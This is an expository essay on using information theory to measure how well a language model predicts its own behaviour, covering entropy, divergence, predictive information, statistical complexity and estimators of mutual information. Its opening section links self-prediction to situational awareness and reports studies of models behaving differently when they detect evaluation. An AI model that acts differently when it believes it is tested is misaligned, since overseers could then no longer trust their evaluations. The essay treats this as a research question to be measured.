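# Measuring how well a model can predict its own future behaviour using information theory

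## What does it mean for a model to predict its own behaviour?

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeating that calculation many times. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, provides a way to measure, usually in bits, how much one observation reduces uncertainty about another. We can use it to ask how many bits of information a model has about what it will do next. The answer depends heavily on what counts as predicting, and the question is trivial on one natural reading.

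Most of the interest in self-prediction comes from AI safety, where it is closely related to situational awareness. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its current situation, such as whether someone is testing it. A model with this knowledge can act on it, and may behave differently under test than in real use. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) sorts situational awareness into five levels and puts a system that predicts its own behaviour at the top level.

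The evidence so far is messy. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, although one would expect models trying to impress an evaluator to do better. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for raised the results a lot if the description was right and lowered them a lot if it was wrong. A yes-or-no label of "aware" would miss this difference. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence on situational awareness as the most contested of any property it reviews, partly because a model that recognises a public test may just have memorised it. A number with a fixed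 definition would make clear what such disputes are about, though it wouldn't settle them.

### How a language model produces text

The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector at every position, and these vectors are called hidden states. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) treats the current hidden state as a summary of everything that came before.

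From the last layer's vector at the last position, the network computes one score for each token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A small separate routine then draws a token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of one-step probabilities:

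$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The routine has one important setting, the temperature. It divides the scores by this number before converting them to probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the network's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the more likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the routine always picks the most likely one. Only the final draw is random, so the same text and the same weights (the numbers the network learned in training) give the same probabilities, apart from rounding errors.

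### Uncertainty in bits

The entropy of a random quantity $X$ is its average uncertainty:

$$H(X)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}$$

The surprise at an outcome is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so an outcome with an even chance carries 1 bit and a one-in-four outcome carries 2. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the example of a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the last four, 1/64 each. The entropy, or average surprise, is 2 bits. If all eight horses were equally likely to win, it would be 3 bits.

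Now take a bettor who doesn't know the odds and works with probabilities $q$ instead of the true $p$. The bettor's log loss is the average surprise under $q$:

$$L(p,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{q(x)}$$

If the bettor thinks all eight horses equally good, the log loss is 3 bits a race. One of those bits is the price of being wrong about the odds. That excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

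$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},\qquad L(p,q)=H(p)+D(p\,\|\,q)$$

Gibbs' inequality states that the divergence is never negative, and that it is zero only when $q=p$. Even a divergence of one bit per observation adds up over many observations. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, imagines someone who expects the four suits in equal numbers in a very large deck from which a friend has secretly removed the black cards. The divergence is 1 bit per card, so if the belief were true, the probability of drawing no black cards in 100 draws would be around $10^{-30}$.

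Chodrow gives the standard reason for using log loss instead of the share of correct guesses. Up to rescaling, log loss is the only score under which forecasters do best by reporting the probabilities they actually believe and which depends only on the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred.

Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about $X$ that comes from learning $Y$:

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$$

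Here $H(X\mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. The suit of a card drawn from a full deck has 2 bits of entropy. Knowing the card's colour gives 1 bit of information about the suit, and knowing its face value gives 0. Mutual information is symmetric, so the suit gives as much information about the colour as the colour gives about the suit.

Conditional mutual information is the same drop for someone who already knows a third thing, $Z$:

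$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=H(X\mid Z)-H(X\mid Y,Z)$$

Someone who already knows a card's colour gains half a bit about its suit, on average, from learning whether it is a heart. The gain is one bit if the card is red and zero if it is black. Prior knowledge can also make a clue more informative. One fair coin toss carries no information about another, but for someone who already knows whether the two matched, seeing one provides a full bit about the other. This added information matters for self-prediction because the practical question is usually how much a model's report adds for someone who already has other evidence.

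### The data-processing inequality

No amount of processing can add information about the thing the data came from. In symbols, if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, a situation written $X\to Y\to Z$, then

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$$

A card's colour is worth 1 bit about its suit, and a report of that colour over a crackling telephone line is worth at most 1 bit. The proof, as Bédard gives it, splits the information that $Y$ and $Z$ jointly carry about $X$ in two ways:

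$$I(X;Y,Z)=I(X;Z)+I(X;Y\mid Z)=I(X;Y)+I(X;Z\mid Y)$$

The last term is zero because $Z$ adds no information once $Y$ is known. Since $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ cannot be negative, the inequality follows.

A language model computes its hidden states from the text, so for a given model a hidden state cannot carry more information about later output than the text that produced it. An observer with the text, the weights and unlimited computing time could work out everything the hidden state contains. If a model can predict itself better than real observers can, it must be because they lack the weights, the computing time, or both.

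### Why predicting the next token is trivial

Suppose that, after some question, a model running at temperature 1 gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1. The sampling routine draws the answer from exactly these probabilities, so they are both the model's forecast of its next token and the true distribution of that token. So $q=p$, the divergence is zero, and the log loss equals the entropy, about 0.47 bits. An outsider who guesses 0.7 and 0.3 has a log loss of about 0.64 bits. By Gibbs' inequality, any other forecast also does worse than the model's own, and a forecaster could beat it only by knowing the random number that the routine is about to use. The result also holds for a sequence of tokens, because log loss still splits into entropy plus divergence when each forecast is conditional on the preceding text. *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory,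 and Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2019) notes that this split holds for conditional forecasts in general. The result also holds at other temperatures for anyone who knows the setting, since they can rescale the probabilities to match.

Even a network with random weights that produces gibberish predicts its next token perfectly, because its predicted distribution is the one the token is sampled from. With human text, the true distribution is that of human writers, so the divergence between the two distributions is positive, and training consists largely of reducing it. A perfect score on one-step self-prediction is therefore not evidence of self-knowledge. A low log loss is not evidence by itself either, since a model that answers "yes" to everything has a log loss of zero.

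### Why looking further ahead is hard

Things change two or more steps out. To find the probability that the token $k$ steps ahead is $a$, the model would have to consider every way of getting there:

$$p(x_{t+k}=a\mid x_{\le t})=\sum_{x_{t+1},\dots,x_{t+k-1}}p(x_{t+1},\dots,x_{t+k-1}\mid x_{\le t})\;p(x_{t+k}=a\mid x_{<t+k})$$

Boyd and colleagues calculate that, with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, predicting the next token takes one evaluation of the network, and predicting the token $K$ steps ahead takes on the order of $V^{K-1}$. For GPT-2 that is about 50,000 evaluations for the second token, 2.5 billion for the third and some $10^{42}$ for the tenth. In a Markov chain, where the next symbol depends only on the present one, the amount of computation grows as $KV^2$, because different sequences that reach the same symbol can share the rest of the calculation. In a neural network they can't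 share it, because each sequence produces a different hidden state.

It is also hard to calculate how likely a whole answer is to have some property, such as ending within thirty words, using one word before another, or being toxic. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) expresses all such questions as a sum over every possible continuation, weighted by its probability. The number of continuations grows exponentially with length.

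In practice, people approximate the sum over possible continuations. The crude method is to run the model many times and count how often the behaviour occurs. Boyd and colleagues sample only from continuations that fit the question and reweight them, which cut the variance of their GPT-2 estimates sixfold for the same computing budget. Yidou-Weng and colleagues replace the model with a simpler one, a hidden Markov model, for which the sum is easy to compute. The plain hidden Markov model's forecasts barely depend on context. For example, after "they fired the", its forecast is almost the same whether the next word is "coach" or "employee". They improved its forecasts by setting its starting point from the language model's hidden states.

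Anyone who can run the model can predict its behaviour well, even by the crude method of running it many times and counting the results. A thousand runs are enough to estimate a 30% refusal rate to within about three percentage points. It is hard to get the same answer without the runs, as a model must when it answers a question about itself straight away.

### Three things that "self-prediction" can mean

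In the loosest sense, a model predicts its own behaviour when its output is regular, so that earlier text helps predict later text. Predictive information, the mutual information between the past and future of a stream, measures how much it helps. For example, a model that counts upwards forever produces a highly regular stream. Anyone who can read the output can estimate this quantity, and the model doesn't need any knowledge of itself for its output to be regular.

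In a more demanding sense, a model predicts its own behaviour if, while it writes one word, its hidden states already contain information about a word it will write much later. The natural measure is $I(H_t;X_{t+k})$, where $H_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$ and $X_{t+k}$ is the token $k$ steps later. In an experiment by Yidou-Weng and colleagues, a simple linear map from the hidden states gave most of the improvement, which is a hint that such information exists and is easy to extract. But the gains were largest for the next few tokens, so this isn't strong evidence of long-range planning. A model can predict its behaviour in this sense without being able to report what its hidden states contain.

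In the third sense, which most experimenters have in mind, the model states its prediction explicitly. Binder, Chua and colleagues (*Looking Inward*, 2024) ask a model what it would do if it received a certain prompt, for instance whether its answer would be an even or an odd number. They then give it that prompt in a separate run and compare the prediction with the answer. They don't ask for the answer itself, because the model could ignore the words "what would you say if" and simply respond to the prompt. They also forbid written-out reasoning. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) uses a variant in which the model must name the first, second or third word of the answer it would give.

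When a model answers a question about its own behaviour, even predicting the first word is no longer trivial, because the probabilities it computes are for the tokens of that reply and may not match its probabilities in the run it is asked about. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might manage the task by self-simulation, in which it computes its answer internally and then the property it was asked about, without writing the answer down. That is plausible when the answer is a single number, but for a story the model would have to fit hundreds of steps into the computation of one short reply, even at temperature 0, where there is only one continuation to follow. Binder and colleagues did find that models struggle to predict their long outputs.

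A model can make a correct statement about its own behaviour without any inner access. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models about themselves and about "capable AI agents in general". The two sets of answers predicted each model's behaviour about equally well.

The data-processing inequality ties statements to hidden states. Let $P$ be the prompt in question, $B$ the behaviour it produces in the separate run, $H$ the hidden states of the run in which the model answers the question about itself, and $S$ its statement. The statement depends on the prompt only through those hidden states, so

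$$I(B;S)\le I(B;H)\le I(B;P)$$

An accurate statement shows that the hidden states contain at least as much information about the behaviour as the statement does. The hidden states may also contain information that doesn't reach the reply, so a poor statement doesn't show that the information is missing.

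## How much does the past of a sequence tell about its future?

Regular output is the loosest kind of self-prediction. Physicists and statisticians developed measures of regularity long before language models existed, using examples such as magnets, dripping taps and written English. These measures treat the output as a sequence of symbols from a fixed alphabet and assume that the sequence is stationary, which means that any given string of symbols is equally likely to occur at every position.

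### The entropy rate

Let $H(L)$ be the entropy of a block of $L$ consecutive symbols. The entropy rate is the growth of this entropy per symbol in the long run. It equals the uncertainty about the next symbol for someone who has seen the whole past:

$$h=\lim_{L\to\infty}\frac{H(L)}{L}=\lim_{k\to\infty}H(X_{k+1}\mid X_1,\dots,X_k)$$

Shannon proved that $h$ is also the number of bits per symbol that the best possible compression needs.

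In the golden mean process, a standard example in this field, a fair coin toss decides each symbol, except that a one always follows a zero, so no two zeros are adjacent. In the long run a third of the symbols are zeros. An observer who counts zeros and ones but ignores their order would measure an uncertainty of 0.918 bits per symbol. For an observer who looks at the previous symbol, the next one is certain after a zero and a coin toss after a one, which is two thirds of the time. The entropy rate is therefore 2/3 of a bit per symbol. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001) make the general point in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* that any regularity an observer misses looks like extra randomness.

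The entropy rate measures how random a source is, but it is a poor guide to structure. Crutchfield and Feldman give two more binary sources that, like the golden mean process, have an entropy rate of exactly 2/3. One produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. In the other, ones come only in runs of even length. The past contains about 0.25 bits of information about the future for the golden mean process, 2 bits for the source with the computed third bit, and 0.9 bits for the source with even runs.

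### Predictive information and the learning curve

To get those figures, start with someone who has seen only $k$ symbols. This person is more uncertain about the next symbol than someone who has seen the whole past, and the learning curve is the difference:

$$\Lambda(k)=H(X_{k+1}\mid X_1,\dots,X_k)-h$$

For a stationary source it never rises as $k$ grows. Adding up the whole curve gives the predictive information, also called excess entropy:

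$$E=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\Lambda(k)=\lim_{L\to\infty}\big[H(L)-hL\big]=I(\text{past};\text{future})$$

The sum of leftover uncertainties, $E$, equals the mutual information between past and future. The mutual information between a block of $k$ symbols and the next $k'$ symbols is $H(k)+H(k')-H(k+k')$. If $E$ is finite, the entropy of a long block of $L$ symbols is close to $hL+E$. When both blocks are long, the terms proportional to length cancel, leaving $E+E-E=E$.

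The name "predictive information" comes from Bialek and Tishby's *Predictive Information* (1999), although physicists already knew the quantity by several other names. Crutchfield and Feldman describe it as the cost of amnesia. If someone who has been predicting a source as well as possible suddenly forgets everything they saw, they will experience a total of $E$ extra bits of surprise before they can predict as well again.

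Bialek and Tishby point out that most of what we observe is useless for prediction. The total information in a sequence normally grows in proportion to its length, but predictive information always grows more slowly than that, so its share of the total shrinks towards zero. For example, a thousand tosses of a fair coin contain 1,000 bits, none of which help predict the next toss. Because mutual information is symmetric, the future contains exactly as much information about the past as the past does about the future.

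Two sources can have the same total predictive information but different learning curves. Any sequence that repeats every five symbols has $\log_2 5$, or 2.32, bits of predictive information, because an observer needs only the current position in the cycle to predict the rest. But Crutchfield and Feldman calculate that finding this position takes 2.4 symbols on average if the repeating pattern is 11000, and 3.2 if it is 10101.

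### How much memory a predictor needs

A good predictor doesn't have to store the whole past. For the golden mean process, it only has to store whether the last symbol was a zero. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, generalise this by grouping pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future. They call each group a causal state. They prove that the causal state predicts the future as well as the entire past does, and that no other set of states can do this with less memory.

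The statistical complexity is the entropy of the causal state $S$:

$$C=H(S)=\sum_s P(s)\log_2\frac{1}{P(s)}$$

*Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* credits the definition to Crutchfield and Young, who also gave a procedure for finding the states. The statistical complexity is always at least as large as the predictive information. The causal state $S$ contains all the information that the past carries about the future, so $E=I(S;\text{future})$, and the mutual information between $S$ and anything else is at most $H(S)$, the statistical complexity.

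Four binary sources show how the three quantities vary. All values are in bits, and the entropy rate is per symbol.

| Source | Rule | Entropy rate | Predictive information | Statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | Every symbol is an independent fair toss | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict alternation | 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sticky chain | Repeats the last symbol with probability 0.9, flips it with probability 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 1 |
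| Golden mean process | Fair toss, except that a one always follows a zero | 0.667 | 0.252 | 0.918 |

None of these sources depends on anything further back than the previous symbol, so the learning curve drops to zero after one observation and the predictive information is simply $H(1)-h$. In the sticky chain, zeros and ones are equally common, so $H(1)=1$. The entropy rate is the uncertainty about whether a flip occurs:

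$$0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.1}+0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9}\approx 0.469$$

That leaves 0.531 bits of predictive information. The fair coin and the strict alternation have the same symbol frequencies, but they are opposites in every column of the table.

In the golden mean process, a predictor must store 0.918 bits of memory to gain 0.252 bits about the future, and storing less would make its predictions worse. The two numbers differ because the future doesn't always reveal which state the process was in. If the next symbol is a zero, the process must have been in the state where it tosses a coin. If the next symbol is a one, which happens two thirds of the time, it is equally likely that the coin produced it or that the rule forced it. The process then behaves the same way in both cases, so later symbols can't settle which it was. One bit of uncertainty about the state therefore remains two thirds of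 the time, or 0.667 bits on average, which leaves $0.918-0.667\approx0.252$ bits shared with the future.

The gap between predictive information and statistical complexity can be much wider. Crutchfield and Feldman describe a machine with three internal states that produces a sequence of 0s and 1s, from which an observer can't always work out the machine's current state. Its predictive information is only about 0.147 bits. But the best predictor has to count the 0s since the last 1, and because that count has no upper limit, there are infinitely many causal states. The statistical complexity is still finite because long runs of 0s are rare. It is about 2.7 bits, roughly eighteen times the predictive information.

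The machine itself uses only 1.5 bits of memory, the entropy of its three internal states, so producing a sequence can take less memory than predicting it. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) defines statistical complexity as the least information required to reproduce a process, on the grounds that prediction amounts to reproduction, but this machine is a counterexample. Someone who could see the machine's internal state would also predict its output better than anyone who sees only the output, with 0.5 bits of uncertainty per symbol instead of 0.678. This is because the machine makes random choices that don't appear in its output. A language model has no such advantage over someone who has its weights and its full text, including any reasoning hidden from users, because all its random choices appear in that text as tokens.

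### Sources with something to learn

The predictive information of a coin with a known bias is zero. If the bias is unknown, however, every toss gives some information about it, and the bias affects all later tosses. Write $I_{\text{pred}}(k)$ for the information that $k$ symbols carry about the whole future. For a source with $p$ unknown parameters, it grows without limit:

$$I_{\text{pred}}(k)\approx\frac{p}{2}\ln k\ \text{ nats}$$

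Intuitively, $k$ observations narrow down a parameter to a range whose width is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$. The number of values we can tell apart therefore grows as $\sqrt{k}$, and picking out the right one takes $\ln\sqrt{k}=\tfrac12\ln k$ nats. For $p$ parameters, the total is $\tfrac{p}{2}\ln k$ nats.

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, derive the formula first for curve fitting, where the unknown parameters are the weights of $p$ known functions and the data contain random noise. To find the probability of the data, they average over all the values $\theta$ that the parameters could have. Once there is a lot of data, only a small region around the best-fitting values $\hat\theta$ contributes to the average. That region shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$ in each of its $p$ directions, so its volume shrinks as $k^{-p/2}$:

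$$P(x_1,\dots,x_k)=\int P(x_1,\dots,x_k\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)\,d\theta\;\approx\;c\,k^{-p/2}\,P(x_1,\dots,x_k\mid\hat\theta)$$

Here $c$ is a factor that doesn't grow with $k$. The entropy of the data is the average negative logarithm of this probability. The factor $k^{-p/2}$ adds $\tfrac{p}{2}\ln k$ to the entropy, and the last factor adds a term proportional to $k$, which cancels out of the predictive information.

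Because a logarithm grows slowly, going from 100 tosses of the unknown coin to 10,000 adds only 3.3 bits of predictive information. The learning curve is the slope of this growth, $p/(2k)$ nats, so after 100 tosses the observer's uncertainty about the next toss is about 0.005 nats higher than if the observer knew the bias.

Bialek and Tishby had already stated that the same logarithmic growth holds for a wide range of time series. Morawski, Després and Rehm (2025), in *How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data*, prove it for data in which each observation may depend on earlier ones even when the parameters are known. Their proof requires a stationary source, weak dependence and probabilities that vary smoothly with the parameters. The leading term is still $\tfrac{p}{2}\ln k$. Since the learning curve $\Lambda(k)$ approaches $p/(2k)$, they suggest estimating the number of parameters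 as $2k\Lambda(k)$. For example, an excess uncertainty of 0.01 nats after 100 symbols implies that the source has about two unknown parameters. This number is a property of the source and does not depend on how many weights a network uses to predict it.

Morawski and colleagues also show that a predictor limited to the last $k$ symbols, however good it is otherwise, has a log loss at least $\Lambda(k)$ above the best achievable, where $\Lambda(k)$ is the learning curve's value at $k$. If its loss is close to this lower bound, a better model won't help much, and only a longer context will.

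Some sources can't be fully described by any fixed number of parameters. Bialek and colleagues simulated three chains of a billion tiny magnets, each pointing up or down. In the first chain, the force between neighbours was the same throughout, and the predictive information levelled off at a constant. In the second, they drew a new force at random every 400,000 magnets, and the predictive information grew as the logarithm of the length. In the third, they also let distant magnets affect each other, so there were many forces to learn, and the predictive information grew as a power of the length. The total entropy looked like a straight line for all three chains, and the differences became visible only after they subtracted that line.

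Morawski and colleagues say that when a source has infinitely many parameters, its predictive information may vanish or grow more slowly than a logarithm. *Thinking about the brain* gives an argument that mostly reconciles this with the power law. If nothing restricts the parameters, an observer can't learn anything and the predictive information is zero. If something does restrict them, such as a requirement that the unknown function be smooth, the observer can learn more detail as data come in, and the predictive information grows fast. Its growth therefore depends on what we assume about the source before seeing any data.

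### What a language model's training loss contains

In training, a language model reads windows of $L$ tokens and tries to predict each token from the ones before it. Its total loss is the sum of its log losses at all $L$ positions. As with any forecast, the log loss at each position is the true uncertainty plus a divergence, $D_\ell$, for the model's errors. By the definition of the learning curve, the true uncertainty about token $\ell$ is $h+\Lambda(\ell-1)$. Adding up the positions gives

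$$\text{total loss}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big[h+\Lambda(\ell-1)+D_\ell\big]=Lh+I_{\text{pred}}(L)+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}D_\ell$$

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) shows that for a perfectly trained model the last sum is zero, and the loss is the entropy rate times the length, plus the predictive information. The entropy rate term is randomness that no model can remove, and the predictive information is the extra loss from starting each window without any context.

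Predictive information is usually a small part of the minimum loss. For a window of 1,000 symbols from the golden mean process, the minimum loss is about 667 bits, of which about 0.25 bits are predictive information. If each window instead contains 1,000 tosses of a new coin, with every bias equally likely, predictive information is about 4.4 bits and the rest of the minimum loss is about 721 bits.

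Riechers and colleagues use the formula to explain in-context learning, the ability of language models to improve at a task using information in their prompt. If a source has any predictive information, a model that minimises its loss must predict later tokens better than earlier ones. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on artificial sources whose learning curves they could calculate exactly. During training, the loss at each position approached the calculated curve. The curve was flat for a biased coin and dropped after one token for their version of the golden mean process. When they drew a coin from a large bag for each sequence, the excess loss fell as $1/(2\ell)$ nats, as expected for one unknown parameter.

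One experiment mixes two books, so the name after "Mr." is always Dursley in half the sequences and always Wonka in the other half. In each sequence, the trained model is unsure about the first name and then confident about all the others. More context doesn't always help immediately. When a model trained on a bag of mostly biased coins was given a fair coin, its loss rose at first because the first few tosses of a fair coin tend to look like evidence of bias.

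For text that a model generates at temperature 1, the divergence is zero at every position. So in principle we could sample many texts, average the model's uncertainty at each position, and estimate the entropy rate and predictive information of its output. This works only if the output is roughly stationary, which is doubtful for a chat answer with an opening and an ending.

### English text at long range

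In 1951 Shannon measured the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. He concluded that the uncertainty per character levels off after about 100 characters of context. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg argued that Shannon's data fit equally well with a curve that keeps falling in proportion to one over the square root of the context length. If the uncertainty kept falling this way forever, the entropy rate of English would be zero. Texts would still contain new information, but less and less per character as they got longer.

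In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) repeated Shannon's game using four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how log loss changed with context length, up to about 10,000 characters. On web pages, the loss kept falling over the whole range, with no sign of levelling off. It fell much more slowly than Hilberg's curve would predict from the short-range data. Poetry was harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia, and its curve seemed to approach a plateau.

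Part of the fall came from a growing group of tokens that the models could predict almost with certainty given enough context. A general reduction in uncertainty about the other tokens contributed about as much. Scheibner and colleagues trained one of the four models themselves, so they could also follow how these abilities developed. Short-range performance quickly came close to its final level, while long-range performance improved much more slowly.

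A model's log loss is only an upper limit on the true uncertainty, so a falling curve might mean that the models use short contexts badly. There is some sign of this, since the models disagreed below 100 characters. Three of the four agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000, which makes it less likely that the long-range fall is specific to one model. Scheibner and colleagues also counted, without using a model, how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance. They found a small amount of mutual information between single characters thousands of positions apart.

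That check shows that distant parts of a text are related, but not that they depend on each other directly. A shared topic would also relate them, just as a coin's unknown bias relates all its tosses, and the loss would fall as the model inferred the topic. Scheibner and colleagues reply that the loss would level off once the topic was clear. On web pages, the loss has not levelled off, even at less than half a bit per character.

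Without a plateau, we can't say what the predictive information of English is. We need the entropy rate to calculate the learning curve, and the measurements show only that this rate is below the lowest loss so far. Even if we knew the entropy rate, the predictive information would be finite only if the learning curve fell faster than $1/k$. Any figure for the predictive information of ordinary text therefore has to come with a context length. The result of Morawski and colleagues may not apply to such text, because it assumes weak dependence.

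### Regular output is not self-knowledge

A twelve-hour clock that shows hours, minutes and seconds cycles through 43,200 positions. Its entropy rate is zero, and its predictive information is $\log_2 43{,}200$, or about 15.4 bits, far more than that of any source in the table. So a system can have high predictive information without any knowledge of its own future.

Predictive information is a property of the data and doesn't depend on any particular class of models. Bialek and colleagues count this as a strength, but it is a serious drawback for studying self-knowledge. Two systems with the same output statistics have the same entropy rate, predictive information and statistical complexity, even if one of them can answer questions about its next output and the other is a recording. Statistical complexity measures the memory of an ideal predictor, but that predictor can be anyone who watches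 the output. In Crutchfield and Jurgens's *Agentic Information Theory* (2025), for example, the predictor is an agent that observes its environment without acting on it.

The measures can also miss self-knowledge. Suppose a program stores a long list of fair coin tosses and prints them one at a time. To an observer who hasn't seen the list, the output is a series of fair coin tosses with no predictive information. But the program could correctly report its next thousand outputs by reading ahead in the list.

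## Can these quantities be estimated in high dimensions?

A program that acts on a stored list of coin tosses can read ahead to see what it will do, but its behaviour looks random from the outside, so a measure of self-knowledge has to include what happens inside the system. The obvious candidate is the mutual information $I(H;B)$ between a model's hidden state $H$ and its later behaviour $B$. Calculating it exactly requires the probability of every combination of hidden state and behaviour, but we have only a sample of $N$ prompts, each with the hidden state and behaviour it produced. Most methods of estimating mutual information from a sample fail at far fewer dimensions than the several thousand in a large language model's hidden state.

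### Why counting fails

The simplest method is to count how often each outcome occurs and put the frequencies into the formula for entropy. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) tested this on the easiest kind of data, strings of independent on-off values. With 1,000 samples, the estimate was already too low for strings of seven or eight values. For longer strings it levelled off at $\log_2 1{,}000$, or about 10 bits, however high the true entropy was, because almost every sample was different and 1,000 outcomes that occur once each give the same estimate as a uniform choice among 1,000. Nothnagel and Geiger calculate that 10,000 samples are enough for a layer of about ten on-off neurons.

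Estimates of mutual information can instead be too high. If every hidden state in the sample is unique, each one occurs with exactly one behaviour, so the state appears to fully determine the behaviour. Pairing 1,000 unique hidden states with 1,000 coin tosses would give an estimate of about 1 bit, although the true value is zero.

Real hidden states are continuous, so we have to sort their values into bins before we can count anything. If each of $K$ dimensions needs $b$ bins to show the relevant detail, there are $b^K$ cells to fill. Ten bins in each of ten dimensions make ten billion cells. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) says that traditional methods often break down beyond about ten dimensions in total.

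One workaround is to measure the mutual information between single neurons instead of whole hidden states. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) does this for hidden states of 1,024 dimensions, sorting each activation into eight bins and averaging the mutual information over sampled pairs of neurons. This is feasible, but it misses any information that only a combination of neurons carries. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026), a study of large populations of neurons, avoids counting joint patterns by assuming that the neurons respond independently once the stimulus is fixed. But neurons in one layer of a language model share their inputs, so we can't expect them to be independent given only the model's later behaviour.

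### Infinite information in deterministic networks

Sometimes the quantity itself is the problem. If a deterministic system has a continuous state, its present state fixes the next one to any number of decimal places, so each extra decimal place we measure adds information. Martius and Olbrich (2018), in *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots*, give the rule for a system whose motion fills $D$ dimensions and whose state we measure with resolution $\varepsilon$:

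$$I_\varepsilon(X_t;X_{t+1})\approx\text{constant}-D\log_2\varepsilon$$

Each halving of $\varepsilon$ adds $D$ bits, without limit, and predictive information grows in the same way. Researchers comparing the movements of robots therefore split predictive information into a part that depends on the resolution and parts that ideally do not.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) makes a similar point about networks that have no internal randomness and use certain common activation functions. In these networks, the mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite if the input is continuous. If the input is discrete, as text is, the mutual information equals the input's entropy whatever the weights are, because different inputs almost always produce different activations, which therefore identify the input. According to *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures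 with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019), this holds even for a layer with a single neuron.

If the behaviour $B$ is discrete, $I(H;B)$ is at most the entropy of $B$, so it can't be infinite. But if the hidden state $H$ identifies the prompt $P$, then $I(H;B)=I(P;B)$. The measure then shows only how far the prompt determines the behaviour, and it would be the same for a layer that identifies the prompt but has computed nothing that helps predict the behaviour. One remedy is to count only the information that a limited predictor can extract, called usable information.

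The other remedy is to blur the hidden state by adding noise or sorting it into bins, but then the answer depends on how much we blur it. For a single number with a bell-shaped distribution of variance $S$ and added noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the information that survives is

$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{S}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

When the noise is already small, halving its standard deviation adds about 1 bit to the information measured in one continuous number, and about 4,096 bits for 4,096 independent numbers. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that estimates for deterministic networks often show a geometric picture that depends on the choice of estimator. A figure for the information in a continuous hidden state therefore means little without the noise level or bin width.

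### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour methods avoid fixed bins. For each sample $(x,y)$, the standard version finds the distance to the $k$-th nearest other sample, taking $x$ and $y$ together. It then counts how many samples lie within that distance in $x$ alone, $n_x$, and in $y$ alone, $n_y$. The estimate is roughly the average of

$$\ln\frac{kN}{n_x n_y}$$

If $x$ and $y$ are unrelated, few of the samples that are close in $x$ are also close in $y$, so the neighbourhood has to be wide to contain $k$ samples, which makes both counts large and the logarithm close to zero. If $x$ and $y$ are strongly related, the same samples are close in both, and the logarithm is large. The estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound. The method fails in high dimensions because all samples tend to be about equally far apart, so even a sample's nearest neighbour is far from it.

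### Trained critics: MINE and InfoNCE

Another approach compares real pairs with shuffled ones. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the distribution of real pairs $(x,y)$ and that of pairs in which someone has matched each $x$ with a random $y$. The Donsker–Varadhan bound states that for any function $T$ that gives each pair a score,

$$I(X;Y)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T]-\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\!\left[e^{T}\right]$$

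where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The two sides are equal when $T$ is the logarithm of how much more likely the pair is among real pairs than among shuffled ones. MINE, a method from 2018, trains a neural network called a critic to find the $T$ that makes the right-hand side as large as possible.

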